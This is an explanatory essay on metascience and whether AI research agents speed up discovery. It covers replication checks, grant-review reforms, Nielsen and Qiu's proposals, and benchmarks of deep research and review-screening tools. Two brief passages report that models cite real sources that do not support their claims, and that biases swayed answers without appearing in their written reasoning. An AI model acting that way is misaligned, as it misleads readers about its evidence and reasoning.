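# Metascience with AI research agents: can reasoning models that search speed up scientific discovery?

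## What are metascience and AI research agents?

Metascience is the study of how science works and the effort to improve it. Metascientists study how researchers choose problems, analyse data, review each other's papers and win grants, and some change one of these practices and measure what happens. A research agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools, such as literature search and code execution, and chooses its own next steps. These agents now do part of the work of scientists and could do part of the work of metascientists, which raises the question of whether they make discovery faster.

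### Studying science and changing it

Metascience includes both describing how science is done and trying to reform it. Elizabeth Collins, in the glossary entry *Meta-science or Meta-research*, writes that it aims to "describe, explain, evaluate and/or improve scientific practices", and much of it only describes. For example, C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *Metascience Is More Important Now Than Ever*, cites a study of more than 295,000 faculty members at US universities, which found that 20 percent of the universities produce 80 percent of the faculty. Ogbunu also reports a fair complaint that scholars such as Bruno Latour had been examining scientists' practice for decades before the field became fashionable.

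A replication project is a good example of a study of science. In SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers retested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. Of the 164 papers they tested, 49 percent replicated by the most common criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). This result is useful even without any reform, because it gives readers a rough idea of how likely a similar paper from that period is to replicate.

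One attempt to change science concerns how funders award grants. Usually a funder recruits outside experts to score the proposals, and a panel chooses among them. Under distributed peer review, each applicant instead scores some of the rival proposals. The UK Metascience Unit, a small government team that runs experiments on the processes of UKRI, the country's largest public research funder, tried this. The unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that the change took about three months off the process, making it 53 to 65 percent faster than typical UKRI calls.

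A faster procedure could still pick worse projects. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, put the same 140 or so proposals through both the applicants' review and the panel's. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that eight out of ten of the proposals that the applicants selected also reached the final stage of the panel's review, so the two groups had broadly similar preferences. The trial could not show whether either group picked the projects that will turn out best.

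In their 2022 essay *A Vision of Metascience*, Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu call metascience "an imaginative design practice" and want people to invent and try many more ways of organising research.

### Three ways to check a result

Researchers have been careless with the names for different kinds of checking. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that helped to run SCORE, admits to this itself: it once gave the name "Reproducibility projects" to work that collected new data, which most people would call replication. In the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), its staff settle on the following usage:

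- Reproduction: the same question, the same data and the same analysis.
- Robustness: the same question and the same data, but other analyses that a reasonable researcher could justify.
- Replication: the same question with independent data.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a psychologist recruits 200 pupils, sends half of them on a twenty-minute walk, and then gives them all a memory test scored out of 100. The walkers score 6 points higher on average, and she publishes the claim that a walk improves memory.

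To reproduce this result, a colleague takes her data file and follows her analysis step by step. He should get 6 points. If he gets 2, somebody has made a mistake. Perhaps a column in the spreadsheet moved, or the paper describes a different calculation from the one she ran.

To test robustness, he keeps her data and changes decisions she could reasonably have made differently. She left out 15 pupils who arrived late, so he puts them back in. She compared plain averages, so he adjusts for age. If the gap stays near 6 points throughout, it doesn't depend on those choices. If it drops to 1 point once the late pupils are included, her finding depends heavily on a decision most readers would have overlooked.

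Replication costs the most. He has to recruit new pupils, say 400 of them at another school, and run the walk and the test again. The original result can pass both of the earlier checks and fail here, because her arithmetic may be right and her choices harmless while her walkers simply happened to have better memories. (The reverse can happen too: a botched calculation may accompany a claim that is true.)

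Even a failed replication may leave the question open. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied the statistical methods SCORE used to decide whether a replication had succeeded. They found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion.

SCORE ran all three checks, and they gave different results. About 74 percent of the papers tested for reproducibility were at least approximately reproduced, but only 34 percent of the robustness reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect, and the replication figure was the 49 percent given above. According to the Center for Open Science, the measures were only weakly related. This matters for AI because reproduction needs only a computer and the original files, whereas replication in most fields needs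 new pupils, patients or cells. An agent could therefore be excellent at reproducing papers without showing which of them are true.

### From language model to research agent

Research agents are built around a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes an answer by making one prediction after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers.

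The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns? A model without the extra training immediately answers "sugar cube" and then reinterprets the clues to fit, reasoning that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model first goes through the clues line by line. It considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, rejects the first two because they have little to do with height or drowning, and answers "coffee bean".

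The intermediate steps, or "chain of thought", use more computing power for each question. They have helped most in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where each step can be verified. They are not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. In *Research with AI Agents*, a review for pathologists, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) cite experiments in which social biases swayed a model's answers but never appeared in its written reasoning.

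A model's training also stops at some date. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item, lists the knowledge cutoff of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 as May 2026, so on its own the model has no information about the paper by van Aert and colleagues, which appeared in September. A model with access to search can look up newer work. It writes a query, software sends the query to a search engine or a database of papers, and the model uses the returned text along with the question to write its answer.

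Search also changes which mistakes to expect. A language model without search sometimes invents references. Lotz and Wenzel report that this becomes rarer when the system actually searches, but that it still cites real, relevant sources that do not support its claims. They put this at roughly a quarter to a half of citations for current models with web search. These errors take longer to catch than invented references, because someone has to read the source rather than just check that it exists.

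*Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of thought, action and observation. The model writes text specifying a tool and how to use it. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the system meets a stopping condition. The scaffold also supplies the memory and tools and, in larger systems, divides the work among several agents. A chatbot that looks something up once and replies is not an agent, because the user decides what happens next.

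Suppose someone asks an agent whether the walking study holds up, without telling it to look for open data. The agent might search for later experiments on exercise and memory, find one with open data, write a script to analyse the data, correct the script after an error message, run it again, and then reply.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, probably the best-known AI system in science, is a specialized tool rather than a research agent. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. This is very useful, but AlphaFold does not read papers, and a person or another program must decide which protein to analyze and what to do with the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly lists AlphaFold 3 among predictors of biomolecular structure and puts agents in a separate row.

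Unlike agents, AlphaFold also gives a confidence level for each part of each prediction, so researchers know when to fall back on other methods. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a long article based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes calibrating confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. The two kinds of system can work together, since a scaffold can give an agent a specialised predictor as a tool. But AlphaFold's successes are poor evidence about agents, because they show what a model can do when people have already fixed the question and have plenty of solved examples to train it on.

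### Doing science and studying it

Agents have two quite different uses in research. One is to do science. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model proposes features of tissue that might be informative and writes the code to measure them. Those measurements could be used to predict, among other things, a tumour's microsatellite status, a genetic property that matters for treatment. People had already narrowed the search a good deal. The model could build its ideas only from a few cell types and tissue compartments, which came from a processing step that relied on pathologists' annotations.

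The other use is metascience, which studies papers, reviewers and grant applications. UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025) lists a project by Michael Thelwall of the University of Sheffield on how reliably language models can review academic work and score its quality. UKRI is also planning a retrospective trial with the Metascience Unit to compare an AI system's conclusions about past grant applications with the decisions people made. Neither project strictly needs an agent, because a model that reads a document and returns a score would be enough.

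The line between using agents for research and using them for metascience is not sharp. An agent is doing chemistry when it reanalyses one old dataset because a chemist needs the answer, and metascience when it reanalyses five hundred to learn how often chemists' results reproduce, though the code may be much the same. Help with research speeds up existing projects, whereas metascience could speed up science by improving funding decisions, which would change which projects exist.

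### Three measures of speed

"Faster science" can mean at least three things. Task time is the number of hours a task takes. Output is the number of papers researchers produce in a year. The discovery rate is the number of new findings per year that survive checking. Google DeepMind describes agents that sift the literature and query databases in minutes instead of hours or days. This is a claim about task time, and it doesn't by itself show how output or the discovery rate would change.

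A hypothetical laboratory tests possible drugs on living cells. The cells' growth rate limits it to 12 compounds a year. Typically, two of the 12 work, and they also work when other laboratories test them. The staff spend 100 hours per compound on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and publish four papers a year.

Now suppose they get an agent that cuts the desk work to 40 hours. The staff spend the saved hours writing. They split their results more finely, add some papers about compounds they have not tested, and publish eight papers a year, but the cells grow no faster. Suppose instead that the agent saves no time but suggests better compounds, so that four of the 12 work.

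| | Desk work per compound | Papers per year | Established findings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Agent does much of the desk work | 40 hours | 8 | 2 |
| Agent only suggests better compounds | 100 hours | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, task time falls by 60 percent and output doubles, but the discovery rate does not rise. In the bottom row, the discovery rate doubles, but a study of working hours or paper counts would find no effect. The numbers are made up, and a real laboratory would probably see a mixture of these effects. If desk work had been limiting the laboratory's discoveries, saving hours would also have raised the discovery rate.

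Task time is hard to measure because one has to decide whose hours to count and where the task ends. Lotz and Wenzel point out that a researcher who gets 10 to 50 references from a ten-minute AI search no longer has to preselect papers but still has to read them. In the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, which did not involve AI, RoRI reports that the average time an individual spent reviewing fell by around 60 percent, while each proposal received at least three times as much reviewing time as usual. Far more people were reviewing, so whether the reform saved time depends on whether one counts hours per reviewer or per proposal. The 53 to 65 percent saving in the UK trial is in calendar time, measured from the submission deadline to the decision, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

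Output is an appealing measure largely because it is easy to count, but a count of papers includes the ones that are wrong. The discovery rate is what most people care about, but it is by far the hardest to measure. Findings vary greatly in importance, so counting them can mislead, and a finding becomes established only after other people have checked it. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can verify a formal proof almost at once. In fields that depend on experiments, checking can take years, and most of the work that agents contributed to in 2025 and 2026 has probably not been checked yet.

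## What did Michael Nielsen propose, and what does he say about AI?

Michael Nielsen is a physicist who did early work on quantum computing, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and later campaigned for open science, the free sharing of papers, data and code. *A Vision of Metascience*, his October 2022 essay with Qiu, is about why scientific institutions improve so slowly and how they could improve faster. AI appears only in an appendix, along with space colonisation and the rise of China and India. Nielsen discussed AI separately in a 2023 talk and a 2026 interview.

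### The space of possible institutions

Nielsen and Qiu use "social processes" as a catch-all for the practices, norms and incentives of science, such as peer review, hiring and the way funders treat risk. They think an alien species that did science would plausibly use mathematics and experiments, but almost certainly wouldn't have all three of PhDs, grant agencies and the h-index (a score based on a researcher's citations), because human institutions owe so much to historical accident. So there should be a huge "design space" of other arrangements, and people have tried very little of it.

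The essay lists a couple of dozen examples. A funder could award 100-year grants to attract work on problems that nobody can study in five years. Universities could insure young scientists against being refused tenure, to encourage them to take more risks. With a premium of $8,000 a year for six years, the payout could exceed $300,000. Funders could publish an "anti-portfolio" of great work they turned down, as the venture capital firm Bessemer does with companies such as Apple and Google. Nielsen and Qiu want many ideas to be tried and expect plenty of failures. They don't claim that any particular idea would work.

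Several eminent scientists told Nielsen and his co-author Kanjun Qiu that changing how science is organised doesn't matter, and that one should just "fund good people doing good work". They answer with the example of maritime insurance, which Genoese merchants invented in the 14th century. A sea captain of the time might have said that shipping needed only good ships and good sailors, yet insurance made people willing to finance voyages that had been too risky. The example shows that a change in organisation can matter a lot, but it is not evidence that science has an equally good invention still to be found.

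Nielsen and Qiu give four reasons why science hasn't found better arrangements, if they exist. A few large funders and universities control most of the resources. Nobody has the authority to change many customs, such as the weight people give to prestigious journals. Scientists who ignore their field's customs may hurt their own job prospects and their students'. And an institute that does outstanding science doesn't grow as a result, the way a successful company would. Grant lotteries show how slow change can be. Somebody seriously suggested them in 1998, and funders didn't begin small trials until the late 2010s.

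The essay's main hope is the "metascience entrepreneur", a person, especially an outsider without a large budget or a powerful office, who tries to make an improvement that can spread across science. The main example is the psychologist Brian Nosek. The big US agencies rejected his metascience proposals in 2007 and 2008, and he mostly paid for his lab with speaking fees until a private foundation offered $5.25 million. In 2013 he took leave from a tenured post to co-found the Center for Open Science. Two years later, a collaboration of 270 people, which Nosek and the Center helped to organise, published its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36 of the replications.

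The Center also built a website where researchers can register their plans, and it promoted Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's design before anyone collects the data. More than 300 journals offered the format by 2022.

Nielsen and Qiu call evidence like this a "decisive result", meaning that it would routinely convince someone who was initially hostile to the conclusion. They apply this standard to their own preferences too. They favour funding people rather than projects, and a careful 2011 comparison of two American schemes supports them. But they admit they would have found reasons to distrust the same kind of evidence if it had favoured funding projects.

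They therefore think metascience needs to combine a design practice that invents new processes, an entrepreneurial discipline that builds and spreads them, and a research field that finds out which ones work. In psychology, research alone failed to change how scientists worked. Anthony Greenwald described many of the field's statistical problems in 1975, and Paul Meehl did so again in 1985. Other scientists cited these papers heavily but went on working as before.

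### Funding by variance

Most funders favour the grant proposals with the highest average score from reviewers. One of Nielsen and Qiu's suggestions is to choose the ones that reviewers disagree about most instead. A funder could measure disagreement by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Here are some invented scores out of 10.

| Proposal | Reviewers' scores | Mean | Variance |
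|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.4 |
| B | 1, 2, 7, 10, 10 | 6 | 14.8 |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.4 |

For proposal B, the distances from the mean are 5, 4, 1, 4 and 4. Their squares add up to 74, and a fifth of that is 14.8. A funder with money for one project would choose A by the usual rule and B by the new one, and would not choose C by either rule.

The essay gives two reasons for preferring B. First, a small chance of an enormous success can be worth more than a good chance of a modest one. If A has an 80 percent chance of producing something worth 10 units, and B has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth 400, then A is worth 8 units on average and B is worth 20. Second, other funders will probably pay for A anyway. If there's a 90 percent chance of that, funding A adds an average of only 0.8 units to what science would otherwise have had.

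This would be uncomfortable for the funder in a way the averages don't show. If it backs 20 independent projects like B, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. With 100 projects, the chance falls below 1 percent. So the rule suits a big funder, or one whose staff can keep their jobs through a very bad run.

I made up the payoffs, and they assume that disagreement among reviewers is a sign of a possible outlier, which a trial would have to establish. Reviewers might have disagreed about Proposal B because it was badly written, or because two of them came from another field.

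Using variance also has two problems. First, it doesn't distinguish enthusiasm from hostility. The scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 and the scores 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 have the same variance, though most funders would feel very differently about them. Second, reviewers who know the rule can game it. If the two who hated B raise their scores to 6, its mean rises to 7.8 but its variance drops to 3.4, so reviewers could block a project by giving it moderate scores instead of low ones. A funder could fix the first problem by also requiring, say, two very high scores. The second is harder to fix, since reviewers would eventually learn the rule.

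### The failure audit

Funders often say they support high-risk research. In 2018 the European Research Council reported that it funded mostly high-risk work and that 79 percent of its projects had achieved a breakthrough or a major advance. Nielsen and Qiu think these two claims are inconsistent. They propose that independent auditors check how a programme's grants turned out. If the failure rate stayed below some threshold, perhaps 50 percent, the funder would fire the programme manager.

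Suppose a programme has made 40 grants and the auditors find that 8 of them, or 20 percent, failed. The manager would be penalised because too few projects failed. This deliberately reverses the usual penalty. Managers normally fear looking foolish when a project fails, which gives them a reason to choose safe projects.

A manager could meet the target simply by funding hopeless projects. A programme with 40 failures passes the audit just as one with 24 failures and 16 breakthroughs does. The audit can show whether a funder takes the risks it advertises, but the funder would need another measure to know whether those risks were good ones.

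Who defines failure would also matter a great deal, because a team may miss its goal but find something else useful. The European figure of 79 percent is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the projects were safe or that the assessors were generous. An outside audit would help distinguish the two, which seems a good reason to run one even if nobody gets fired.

### Ricón's objections

José Luis Ricón, a blogger who had written about 80,000 words on metascience, responded seven weeks later in *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* (Nintil, 2022). He considers the design space "large but not vast" and expects most of the gains to be marginal.

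Nielsen compares scientific institutions to restaurants. Millions of restaurant owners are free to try whatever they like, but nearly all end up with a kitchen, seats and a menu, because people everywhere need to eat, like variety and enjoy company. Scientific institutions may have converged for similar reasons. Even young aliens would presumably start out knowing little, learn best by doing, and need someone experienced to show them how, so their training would look much like a PhD.

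I think similarity is weaker evidence of good design among universities than among restaurants, for a reason that Ricón partly grants. Anybody can open a restaurant, and unpopular formats go out of business, but science has a few big funders and no comparable way for a better institution to displace a worse one.

The objection about experiments is more serious. Psychology changed because replication gave reformers a clear test, and most questions about funding have no such test. Ricón points out that entrepreneurs, who at least have profit to go by, still can't agree on whether a company needs a second founder. Unlike Ricón, Nielsen and Qiu are optimistic about learning to produce decisive results, though they concede it will take thousands of people many decades.

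Part of the disagreement is about what science is for. Ricón would rather have a better CRISPR (the gene-editing tool) than the next quantum mechanics. If most of the useful fields already exist, society should spend its money on them, but if most of science still lies ahead, it should explore. He gives the example of a funder with $100,000 a year for two years, who could pay for one more student on a promising gene-editing project at the Arc Institute, a well-funded research organisation, or back a small lab whose proposal split its reviewers. Under funding by variance, the money would go to the small lab, whereas Ricón would judge the two cases on their merits.

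The 2022 essay already gave diminishing returns as a partial answer. Another $10 million for Harvard pays for something Harvard didn't think was worth funding with its first few billion, while a new institution spends the money on its best idea. But this only helps the small lab if its best idea is better than Arc's next one, and someone has to compare the two ideas to know that.

Ricón also predicted that academic metascience would not strongly influence the next big reform at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, or the next new institution. Later events count somewhat against this pessimism. IFP, a think tank that had campaigned for metascience units, reports in *Science agencies need metascience units* that the US National Science Foundation requested one in its budget for 2027, and that the NIH is setting up an office that will do economic research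 and support replications. These offices haven't yet shown that they can change how their agencies award money. They also belong to the big funders, whereas Nielsen and Qiu hoped for outsiders and expected people working inside funders to achieve only incremental change.

Ricón would instead make experiments in the life sciences easier to reproduce and save scientists time. Researchers spend many hours applying for grants, pipetting and cleaning equipment, and if new ideas come mainly from hours spent thinking, then "we can buy more science by buying more time". Many people now make the same argument for giving scientists AI, which depends on the time saved on tasks leading to discoveries.

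### AlphaFold 2 as a prototype

In *How is AI impacting science?*, a talk at a metascience conference in Washington, Nielsen (2023) treats AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as a "concrete prototype" for using AI across science. He asks how anyone can know that such a system is right, and whether people can learn anything general from it.

The protein field had an unusually good answer to the first question. In the 1990s a group at Johns Hopkins University wrongly claimed to have largely solved structure prediction. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has made such false claims much harder to get away with. Every two years the organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out, and the competitors submit predictions before the results arrive. The score is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that the model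 puts in the right place. Through the 2010s the winner typically scored between 30 and 50. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the hardest category.

A blind test shows that a system hasn't simply memorised the answers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system handles proteins unlike those in the test. Nielsen describes an experiment on OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, in which its developers removed 95 percent of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data and retrained it from scratch. It still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had been the best in the world only a few years before. But Nielsen called the results for mutated and artificially designed proteins "an exciting mess".

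Google DeepMind has published predicted structures for about 215 million proteins, around a thousand times as many as experimenters have determined. Several biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept one of these predictions as true on its own, but that a prediction was a very helpful starting point and could save months of work.

Experiments are sometimes less reliable than AI predictions. Nielsen cites a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins, which found that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures from NMR, a laboratory technique that uses magnetic fields. One of the researchers who made the comparison had helped to pioneer NMR for this purpose. Experimenters infer a protein's structure from measurements with the help of a good deal of theory, so a better model can reveal mistakes in what they inferred. Nielsen expected validating AI's answers to become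 a major subject for metascience.

CASP works because independent answers become available soon after the predictions. When an agent proposes a cause for a disease, there is usually no independent answer to check it against that soon.

On the second question, whether people can learn from these systems, the talk's best examples come from outside biology. After researchers published the games of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself, the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, began to advance the pawn on the edge of the board much more often, 333 percent more with white. He also changed his openings, lost no classical games in 2019 and gained 37 rating points. Nielsen says nobody knows how much of this came from AlphaZero. Even if all of it did, a player can copy a move without understanding why it is good.

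To find out why, one can try to look inside the model. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a small neural network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, like a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised its examples and failed on everything else. After much more training it could add pairs it had never seen. Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks working out what had changed, and found that the network turned each number into a wave. In simplified form:

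e^(2πikx/113) × e^(2πiky/113) = e^(2πik(x + y)/113)

Here x and y are the numbers to add, and k sets the frequency of the wave. The network multiplies the two waves, which adds their exponents, and then finds the answer z whose wave cancels the result. This is like turning a dial x steps, then y more, and reading where it stops. Training penalised complicated solutions, and this one was simpler than a long list of memorised sums.

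Nielsen wonders whether similar work on AlphaFold could uncover simple principles of protein structure, which would be a different kind of contribution from predicting individual structures. But understanding a tiny network that does addition took weeks, and AlphaFold 2 has 93 million learned parameters, so I wouldn't expect much from this approach until someone uses it to extract a new principle of biology.

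After the talk, someone asked about messier problems, which lack the large, clean datasets that protein research has. Nielsen answers in an afterword that a year earlier he would have expected AI to struggle with them, but he had since come to think that models could apply what they learn in one domain to another where data is scarce. AlphaFold does some of this, since it is also trained to fill in missing parts of evolutionary sequences, which are far more plentiful than known structures. Informed people also suspected that ChatGPT wrote better code than a specialised tool because it had also trained on ordinary text, though Nielsen acknowledges that this is gossip.

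He predicted that within a few years AI would be "surprisingly good" at messy problems with little prior data, and that general models would gradually overtake specialised ones. Today's research agents run on general models. But reasoning models have helped most where their work is easy to check, so their success only weakly supports his prediction about messy problems.

### Where the bottleneck moves

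By April 2026 Nielsen was emphasizing experimental data instead. In *Michael Nielsen*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that AlphaFold "really isn't about AI". Scientists spent billions of dollars over several decades determining about 180,000 protein structures by experiment, and DeepMind's model, fitted to those structures at the end, was a tiny fraction of the total investment. He still considers the AI impressive. But few other fields have a dataset like this one, and an agent can't get one by reading.

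In his 2023 talk, Nielsen noted that OpenFold performed about as well when its developers trained it on only 10,000 structures as when they used the full set. AlphaFold might therefore have needed far fewer structures than it had. Still, determining 10,000 structures takes a great deal of laboratory work, and AlphaFold also drew on huge databases of protein sequences.

Patel asked how AI could speed up science when the verification loop, the path from an idea to a test of whether it is right, is so often long. Nielsen answers that science tends to get stuck where its existing methods don't apply. Scientists already use what worked before, so the problems that remain are the ones where it fails. If AI makes a known method easier to use, research will speed up until it reaches the next problem that known methods can't solve. He thinks AI certainly helps with some bottlenecks, but that we can't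 tell from this whether it will help with the rest.

Programmers may already be seeing this. Nielsen says that friends who used to spend three weeks on a prototype can now build one in three hours, and that many of them have run short of interesting design ideas. Before, they could come up with lots of ideas while writing the code. There is no quick test for whether a design idea is interesting.

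This is only an anecdote, but it is relevant to Ricón's advice to give scientists more time. People may do some of their thinking during tedious work, so removing that work may free up fewer useful hours than it seems to. But a programmer who can try ten designs in a week may learn things she would never have learned from one. I don't know which effect is larger, and it probably differs between people.

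In the interview, Nielsen and Patel also discuss whether a large predictive model counts as an explanation. Nielsen sees three possibilities: it's only a useful tool, it contains small explanations that people can extract, or it's a new kind of object that scientists will learn to merge, simplify and work with in its own right. Patel worries that a model trained on the movements of the planets in 1500 would just have kept refining Earth-centred astronomy. Nielsen suggests that researchers could force such a model to find simpler and simpler accounts of the data, though neither could point to a system that has reached a new theory this way.

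Patel then proposes giving different AI thinkers different starting assumptions and keeping all their research programmes alive for a long time. Nielsen calls the point about keeping programmes alive "very important and central". He gives the example of astronomers who explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way but found no planet, because the error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody could have known in advance which oddity required a new planet and which a new theory, so science needed people working on both ideas.

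The 2022 essay's case for a variety of institutions is similar. Agents could make variety easier to achieve by exploring ideas that no laboratory has the staff for. They could also reduce it, because many agents running on the same model and reading the same papers may well make the same guesses.

### Joining agents to the 2022 programme

The main text of the essay, the talk and the interview contain no plan for using research agents to reform scientific institutions. As of December 2025, the newest item in Nielsen's own list of metascience writing, *metascience*, was the 2023 talk. What follows therefore extends his ideas, and he may not agree with it.

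Many of the 2022 proposals involve a lot of reading and analysis, which agents could do, followed by a decision that someone with money or authority has to make.

| Proposal | Work for agents | Decision for an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Funding by variance | Measure disagreement in past reviews and trace what became of the projects | Release the scores, and fund work that some reviewers hate |
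| Failure audit | Compare what each grant promised with what it produced | Accept an outsider's definition of failure, and dismiss a manager |
| Anti-portfolio | Match rejected applications to later discoveries | Publish the embarrassing cases |
| Tenure insurance | Estimate the risk of refusal and the premium | Put up the capital and sell the policies |
| 100-year grants | Search the literature for questions that need a century of data | Commit an endowment |

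The failure audit looks like the best fit. It requires reading hundreds of applications, final reports and papers, which is slow and expensive for people. Some records of awarded grants are public, so an outsider could start without permission. However, public summaries include less detail about a project's aims than the application did, and a person would still need to check a sample of the agent's verdicts.

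Funding by variance is harder for outsiders to study because funders generally keep reviewers' scores and rejected applications private. IFP argues that metascience units should start with questions they can answer using tools only they have, including administrative data. Nielsen and Qiu expect the rule to attract riskier applications, but a funder would have to try it to find out, because even complete records of past applications can't show what people would have submitted under a different rule.

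Psychology's history suggests that making analysis easier would not be enough to reform a field. Greenwald and Meehl had supplied good analysis decades before psychology reformed. The field eventually changed because of a very large empirical result, together with new tools, new publishing formats and years of persuasion. Agents might let a small group of outsiders produce some kinds of large result that would once have taken hundreds of people, such as reproducing thousands of published analyses. Agents could not have run the 100 psychology replications on their own, because those needed new data. They also would not remove the four obstacles in the essay. For example, a young scientist who publishes in an unusual way would still have to face a hiring committee, however good the evidence for the new way is.

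## How does a reasoning model with search do research, and where does it fail?

A deep research tool is a research agent that takes a question, searches for sources and returns a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all offer one. The agent has to get many steps right in a row, and in tests from 2026 it was much better at some steps than at others.

Suppose someone asks such a tool whether longer grants lead to more novel research.

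### Breaking up the question and searching

The question is too vague to search for directly, so the agent first splits it into parts. It has to decide how long a "long" grant is, and whether "novel" means that a paper combines ideas in an unusual way or that other scientists cite it a lot. Medical reviewers define their questions with a standard form called PI/ECO, which stands for population, intervention or exposure, comparison, and outcome. Here the population might be biologists with grants, the intervention a seven-year grant, the comparison a three-year grant paying the same amount per year, and the outcome a particular measure of novelty. The agent can then use these definitions to decide which studies count as evidence. A study of seven-year grants with no comparison group is on the right topic but isn't enough to answer the question.

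The agent then writes search queries. A search for "grant duration and novelty" will find papers that use those words, but an economist may have written about "funding horizons" and "exploration" instead, so the agent needs to word the query several ways. For each query, the search software returns a ranked list of titles and abstracts.

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search like this misses. They started from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. A meta-analysis combines the results of all the eligible studies on one question. About 50 annotators recorded each meta-analysis's question, eligibility rules and included studies. The researchers then mixed the included studies into a collection of 140,585 articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and tested whether AI systems could find them for 86 of the meta-analyses.

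The search itself went well. A search program the team trained for the task put 91.7 percent of the right articles in its top 200 results. Its top 100 contained 84.2 percent of them, compared with 64.6 percent for ordinary keyword search. However, on average only about 17 of the 200 results were right articles. The collection was also far smaller than the whole scientific literature.

All the search methods did poorly on two questions. One was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, which is seldom mentioned in the titles of the relevant papers. The trained program's top 100 results included fewer than 30 percent of the relevant articles. A search for studies of grant length could easily have the same problem, because a paper evaluating a funding scheme may give the length of the grants only in its methods section.

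### Choosing which studies count

Next the agent decides which results to keep, and the systems lost far more at this step. Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of system. In the "one pass" systems, a model received 200 titles and abstracts along with the eligibility rules and wrote the whole report at once. ProtoMA, the team's own design, screened each article separately before writing. GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, ran several rounds of its own searches.

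| System | Right articles found by the search | Right articles listed in the report | Listed articles that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one pass | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM-5.1, one pass | 91.7% | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoMA with GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% |

When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the right articles, its reports still listed just 48.0 percent of them, so confusion from wrong articles can't fully explain the omissions. The one-pass reports named 10 to 13 articles on average, while the answer key averaged 19.5, so part of the problem may be that a model writing a report stops listing studies too early. Stopping early can't explain ProtoMA's result, because ProtoMA made a separate decision about every article and still rejected about half of the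 right ones it had found.

These figures probably make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. The models saw only titles and abstracts, while the human reviewers could read the papers. The answer key also left out about a third of the studies in the test reviews, because the team couldn't match their titles to PubMed. Still, the reports' overall conclusions (positive, negative or mixed) agreed with the published ones only 51 to 62 percent of the time, which is poor for a choice among three options.

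Screening goes much better when designers make it a separate task and tune the instructions. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test of otto-SR, a workflow for systematic reviews, which are literature reviews that follow a fixed protocol. The workflow uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data, according to the UBC Wiki. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7 percent of the studies that the original reviewers had included, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7 percent. Both correctly rejected about 98 percent of the rest.

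The team then had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for its medical reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews included 64, though some of the extra studies may have been newer. After two people checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. This is the best evidence that automated reviewing can change what readers should believe, as well as save time.

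But the developers were testing their own tool, and as of 2026 they had not released it. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, found that the evaluations rarely included safeguards a reader could verify. Other results are more mixed. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 15 screening models, which kept 81 percent of the eligible studies on average (confidence interval 62 to 92 percent).

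A screening system can miss fewer relevant studies if it accepts more irrelevant ones. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, on a review that began with 42,981 records. They combined the models' votes and set a low threshold for acceptance. On the test sample, this method kept every relevant paper, though nearly three quarters of the papers it accepted were irrelevant. It still would have cut human screening work by about 90 percent.

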